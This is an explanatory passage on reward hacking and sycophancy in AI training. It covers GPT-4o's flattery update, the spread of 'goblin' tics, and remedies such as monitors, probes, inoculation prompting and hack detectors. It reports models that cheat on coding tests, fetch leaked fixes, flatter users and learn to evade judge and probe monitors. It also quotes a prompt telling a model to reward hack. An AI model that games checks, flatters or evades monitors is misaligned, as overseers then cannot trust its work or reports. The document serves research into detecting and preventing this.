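OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

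*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. In the update the paper discusses, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement.

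A small change in reward weights can reverse which reply training favors. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the reward for predicted thumbs-ups gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher total once the second reward counts for more than half as much as the first. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its own.

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

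The user trial was a weak safeguard because it partly measured what the model had been trained to increase. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will score well on those ratings whether or not its advice is good. The testers' unease was less systematic, but it wasn't simply a product of the same reward.

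The ratings may not have been the only cause. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared leaked copies of the system prompt from before and after the Sunday fix. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". An OpenAI employee said at the time that this prompt had unintended effects, but OpenAI's longer explanation mentions the prompt only as part of the fix. OpenAI has not published tests of the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt, which would have helped separate the two causes.

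In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but gave little detail about the training or the failed checks. Willison criticised this account as "relatively thin" and compared the second, longer one to a good report on a technical outage. OpenAI might not have published the longer account without public pressure.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

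A much less harmful habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", took far longer to explain. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the increase didn't look especially alarming at the time.

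Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures. Because the compared outputs answered the same task, differences in difficulty can't explain this result, although they can explain the one in the Qwen team's table. Outputs with goblins may still have been more playful in other ways that the reward favored. Deleting the mentions and scoring the same outputs again would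 show how much the words themselves affected the score.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some outputs that mentioned goblins were also among the sample answers OpenAI used to train later models, which made those models more likely to mention goblins. A search of the sample answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

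In March OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI told it in the Codex system prompt not to talk about them. The company had published the prompt, so the public could read the instruction before OpenAI explained it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice.

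OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI doesn't report a model trained without the reward for comparison. The drop in mentions of goblins after OpenAI withdrew the personality shows only that fewer people were asking for that style.

### Who noticed, and how

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes to a reviewer | Anthropic | About three days of training | Training outputs and prompts |
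| Overselling by coding agents | Users, then Transluce | Unknown | Full sessions |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Users and OpenAI | About two days after full release | User feedback and a list of recent changes |
| Goblins | Users and OpenAI staff | Months to find the cause | Word counts by personality, scored training outputs |

Problems are easier to detect in code because an agent leaves a list of the commands it ran. If it claims that the tests passed, anyone with the full session can look for the test run. Chat has no similar record for checking whether praise is deserved. A single compliment or mention of a goblin may suit the conversation, so the problem becomes clear only when someone compares many replies.

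However, companies don't always catch problems in code sooner. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because the change was obvious and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The goblins were rare and harmless, so there was less reason to investigate them. The models' misuse of OpenAI's internal system was much more serious than either, and it went unnoticed for over two months.

How well OpenAI could diagnose each problem depended mostly on what it had saved. For the goblins, it could compare one reward's scores for different answers to the same task. Its explanation of the flattery is weaker because OpenAI released several changes together, and it called that explanation an early assessment.

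These cases are all public because someone noticed them and a company or research group decided to publish. Any problems that nobody noticed or that companies fixed quietly are missing, so the cases can't show how common such failures are. Publication often followed events that had already drawn attention. OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o after users complained, and about goblins after people found the strange instruction. Anthropic described its February rollback six months later, while responding to incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

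The companies' admissions of their own mistakes are fairly credible, since they had little to gain by inventing them. Their explanations of the causes warrant more caution, because outsiders can't examine the rewards or repeat the training. Anthropic may already have the data for a better test. It trained Mythos Preview twice from the same saved copy, once before and once after changing the environments, and could publish how often each version wrote to the imaginary reviewer.

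## Trials of remedies

Measures against cheating can get in the way of honest work. A coding agent without network access can't install a missing package, and a monitor that penalizes cheating will sometimes penalize correct programs. A useful trial therefore measures both cheating and honest performance.

### Removing the opportunity

Thaman tested four changes to the environments of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, whose shortcuts include a folder containing the grader's answers. The table shows how often the 13 finished models used an exploit under each change.

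| Change | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Removal of files that the task doesn't require | 4.1% |
| Strict reading of answers and protected grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four changes, the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The model o3, which had copied a list of answers from the folder, did the same task honestly when the folder was gone. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, but there were only 6.5 points to remove, so some of the changes must block the same exploits.

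Part of the drop in exploits was automatic, because opening the answer folder counted as an exploit and the folder was no longer there. The steady completion rate is more informative because it suggests that the models seldom needed the shortcuts. But the trial involved no training, so the models did not have thousands of attempts to find a way around the new protections.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes reinforcement learning on real software bugs whose fixes were already public. As was standard at the time, the team removed the links from each project to its online copy, along with the branches and tags that might reveal later changes. Later in training, the agents began to restore the links, download fresh copies of the project or fetch its pages from the web.

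Cutting off the network would have stopped this, but the agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent why. Manual inspection of the agents' sessions then found that the cheating had effectively disappeared. With the block in place, the average session grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team takes as a sign that the model was learning to work on long problems.

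A rule that looks for particular words can miss the same request in another form, and the team doesn't report how many sessions it inspected. *CodeLift* (2026) took a stricter approach, turning off the network and replacing each project's history with a single entry. This is safer but rules out tasks that need outside information.

*SWE-Master* (2026) offers some evidence that blocking a shortcut affects what a model learns. Throughout training, its environment intercepted attempts to retrieve fixes and returned a warning. When the team lifted the restriction on the trained model, its performance fell slightly. The team thinks the model had never learned to use the shortcut well, so trying it was less successful than solving the problem.

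### Qwen's monitor

The next remedy leaves some shortcuts open but makes them unprofitable. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that the Qwen team used while training Qwen-Turbo:

1. Software records each session's commands, network access, file changes and final patch.
2. The monitor compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request.
3. If it finds a match, it applies a penalty to the tokens involved.
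4. At intervals, a reviewing agent reads a sample of sessions, concentrating on those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team adds any new recurring trick to the list.

The team counts a pass as clean if the patch passes the tests without setting off the monitor. On average across three benchmarks, the share of tasks passed with a detected hack fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary benchmark score is the sum of these two shares.

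| Benchmark | Clean passes, without monitor | Clean passes, with monitor | All passes, without monitor | All passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the ordinary score would conclude that the monitor had made the model nearly eight points worse.

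The rise in clean passes probably overstates the gain in ability. The clean score counts every hacked task as a failure, but the unmonitored model could have solved some of them honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could in Cursor's review. The monitor used for the penalty also counted the hacks, so any hack it missed would count as a clean pass. Testing both versions of the model without access to the fixes would avoid both problems.

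In the introduction, the team attributes these results to both the monitor and the filter that removes badly specified tasks. However, the comparison is between runs with and without the monitor, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed to the improvement.

### How good does a monitor have to be?

Whether a penalty works depends on how often the monitor catches a hack, how often it accuses an honest attempt, and how hard the task is. Suppose that a successful hack and a correct program both earn 1 and that the penalty is w. Let r be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. A hack then earns 1 − wr on average and an honest attempt earns s − wf, so honest work pays better when

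w(r − f) > 1 − s.

If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time and the penalty equals the reward for a correct program, r − f must exceed 65 percentage points. Doubling the penalty halves that threshold, and easier problems also lower it.

Wong and colleagues tested several monitors in their November 2026 experiments, in which Qwen3-4B can replace the function that tests its code. One was a judge model, Qwen3 235B. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations as the policy writes. They also simulated monitors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. The table shows the monitors' error rates before training.

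| Monitor | Hacks flagged (r) | Honest attempts flagged (f) | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Judge model | 67% | 3.5% | 64 points |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 41 points |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Hacking usually began to increase rapidly when honest attempts were succeeding about 35% of the time, so only the first monitor clearly meets the requirement. Most runs with the judge or the probe ended in hacking. The judge classified about 86% of all programs correctly but missed a third of the hacks.

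Error rates can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated monitors did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors' mistakes were random, but the judge and the probe made mistakes in patterns that the policy learned to exploit. Under the judge, hacks came to look more like ordinary work. The share followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

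The evasion also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three of the runs, the original judge's accuracy on the policy's output fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judge models fell by 30–34%. Adding a second judge may therefore protect less than a developer expects. A stronger judge helped. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the trained policy solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had looked about equally accurate beforehand.

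The policy first evaded the probe by using hacks that the probe already missed. Later in training, the policy's internal activity also shifted, which lowered the probe's scores. This shift is more worrying because it might also mislead other tools that read a model's internal states. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment prevented hacking when the team repeated those runs. It still suppressed hacking when the problems came in a new order, but the policy's internal activity shifted again.

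### Penalize or discard?

When a monitor flags a rollout, the trainer can penalize it or leave it out of the update. A penalty makes the flagged behavior less likely, but it also creates an incentive to avoid detection. Discarding the rollout removes most of that incentive but does nothing to discourage the hack, and hacks that the monitor misses keep their full reward.

Discarding the rollouts flagged by the probe prevented the shift in the policy's internal activity, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe couldn't detect. Discarding the rollouts flagged by the judge brought no benefit. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when the team doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up writing only wrong programs that scored well with the probe.

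The same researchers had compared penalizing hacks with discarding them on this loophole in 2025, with three runs per setting. With a perfect monitor, both methods worked, and both produced models that were better at programming than models trained without the loophole. The hacking rate stayed at about 0% with penalties but reached 0.9% with discarding. Under discarding, the policy kept trying to replace the test function because the trainer discarded only the attempts that succeeded as hacks.

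In those earlier runs, a penalty from a probe that was only 80% accurate eliminated hacking, while a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate left an average hacking rate of 15%. The 2026 study, which used a different kind of probe, found the reverse. Its result deserves more weight because it trained for twice as many updates and repeated each setting ten times. With only three runs, one that starts hacking can greatly change the average.

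Wong and colleagues recommend flagging more rollouts even if this causes more false alarms, using the strongest available judge, and including easier problems. When the monitor is a probe, they recommend discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them. They warn that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

These monitors judged only the program, because the policy wrote no reasoning before it. Penalizing a model for its visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

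### Giving permission during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit what else a model learns from reward hacking when some hacking is expected. Developers tell the model in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed, then leave this text out when they deploy the model. In one of their prompts, Jose and Stastny told the model that the training run was a search for weak environments and added, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity".

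Permitting the hack in the prompt is meant to break the link between cheating and bad character that models may pick up from human writing. Hacking is then consistent with being helpful, so training is less likely to change the model's other behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced broader misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's 2025 study.

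Inoculation does not reliably prevent hacking itself. In the 2025 runs with the replaceable test function, some inoculated models rarely hacked once the permission was removed, while others almost always did. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested inoculated models on coding tasks under four prompts and found average hacking rates between 23% and 45%, with wide variation between runs. Without any remedy, the rate under the training prompt was 49.8%. The paper's method, which constrains how training changes the model, suppressed hacking under all four prompts and kept the gain in accuracy.

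### Misbehavior that waits for a cue

A more serious objection is that inoculation may hide misalignment. A model that learns to misbehave only when a certain prompt is present will look fine in tests without that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning models on bad examples with an inoculation prompt and then testing them with different prompts.

One experiment used a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same answer format as those examples. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models almost never gave that name without an instruction, but did so nearly every time with the original one. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the name back in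 some models, and so did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The shared wording seems to have mattered more than the meaning. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording had this effect, so the choice of prompt makes a large difference.

The effect also appeared when GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the test prompt told it to be truth-seeking or honest. Ordinary GPT-4.1 did not.

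Two features of Anthropic's training probably reduce the danger. Its models learn from their own output, because they are trained with reinforcement learning, and they reason before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each feature separately, by training models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. With the original inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on examples with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

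The experiments didn't test reinforcement learning itself. Their bad examples were also more blatant than most reward hacks, which may make the misbehavior harder to explain away. So the experiments show that a clean result on standard tests isn't enough to rule out hidden misbehavior, but not how much of it remains in a commercial model.

Other common remedies can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o seemed well behaved in standard tests, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a coding format. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code left only 0.41% of answers misaligned in that format.

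Researchers have started to look for ways to remove the cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training in which the model sees the inoculation prompt again and learns to answer as it would without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that when the prompt is replaced with an invented token that users would never type, ordinary English synonyms for the token could still bring out misaligned behavior.

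### Finding the hacks

Every monitor depends on recognizing a hack in a long session. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this with 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contained at least one hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, which covered 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers checked them. The detectors read the sessions either one at a time or in groups of up to ten that mixed hacked and honest sessions.

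The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups of sessions. Macro F1 averages a model's performance on hacked and honest sessions, so it falls when the model misses hacks or raises false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set this evenly divided, so 45% is very poor. The models mostly erred by missing hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed most of the hacks.

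Reading sessions together helps because an unusual move stands out against normal ones. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, so a trainer could compare them with little extra work. But detectors named the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the sessions in a group were honest than when only 25% were. Once a policy hacks in most attempts, the monitor has fewer honest examples to compare against and may become less reliable when it is most needed.

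The detectors did fairly well on mechanical hacks, such as changed tests, and badly on those that required them to understand what the user wanted. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the session had accepted the result. Real users often accept work that they haven't checked, so a training monitor with this tendency would miss many hacks that deceived the user. The models tested date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. A language model wrote the hacks on request, so they may differ from those that a policy discovers in training.

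Detection can also help after training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) monitors a trained model with a probe and adjusts the model's internal activity only when the probe's score passes a threshold. This reduced hacking while limiting the effect on other work. Because the model isn't trained against the probe, it can't learn to evade it.

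### Correcting rewards for conversation

A reward model that favors long replies can be corrected without retraining. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, presented in 2025, Zeyu Huang and colleagues estimate how much of each score comes from length and subtract that amount. Suppose replies of about 400 words score 1.5 on average and replies of about 100 words score 0.5. A long reply that scores 1.8 is then 0.3 above the average for its length, and a short reply that scores 1.0 is 0.5 above, so the short reply ranks higher after the correction.

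Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the average score by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. Policies trained with corrected rewards also did better in comparisons that adjusted for length. The method assumes that length itself should not affect a reply's score. If the long replies in a collection really are better on average, the correction also removes some of the reward they should get for quality.

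Another approach is to score something that extra length can't easily improve, as the Qwen team did with its interactive judge for web pages.

The clearest trial of remedies for sycophancy comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained a medical chatbot with half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Their first probe flagged only 18% of sycophantic replies, and penalizing those made no difference. They then lowered the probe's threshold, discarded flagged replies and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half credit, and medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Using a stronger judge model with similar changes reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points with no measurable loss of accuracy.

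In a test, the improved probe caught 75% of sycophantic replies but still flagged 48% of the others, so the trainer discarded many good replies. This was acceptable in the trial because a four-billion-parameter model needs little compute to produce more. The trial also had a physician's answer for every question, which let the team measure whether sycophancy had fallen, but no such answer exists when a user asks whether a business plan or an apology is any good.

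The same approach had mixed results when the policy wrote short biographies and learned to invent facts. An improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 86.2 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9.

### What companies have used

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in commercial training, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). Mythos Preview still tried to cheat in some of AISI's tests, but this is weak evidence of whether the method worked, because it is mainly meant to limit the wider effects of hacking.

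Commercial developers have also repaired environments and monitored training, at Anthropic and in the Qwen projects. Before reinforcement learning for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi collected cases in which the model had cheated. Xiaomi had the model examine the faulty reasoning, rewrite the step where it went wrong and continue honestly, then trained it on the corrected sessions. The company reports that this improved the model's alignment. It also prepared the environments to keep solutions out of the model's reach, searched them for exploits and audited sessions throughout training.

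Companies have good reason to combine several protections, but that makes it hard to tell which one worked. Qwen's monitor is the main exception, since the team published results with and without it. The detailed comparison of penalties and discarding used a model with four billion parameters, and larger models may get around a monitor in ways this one did not.
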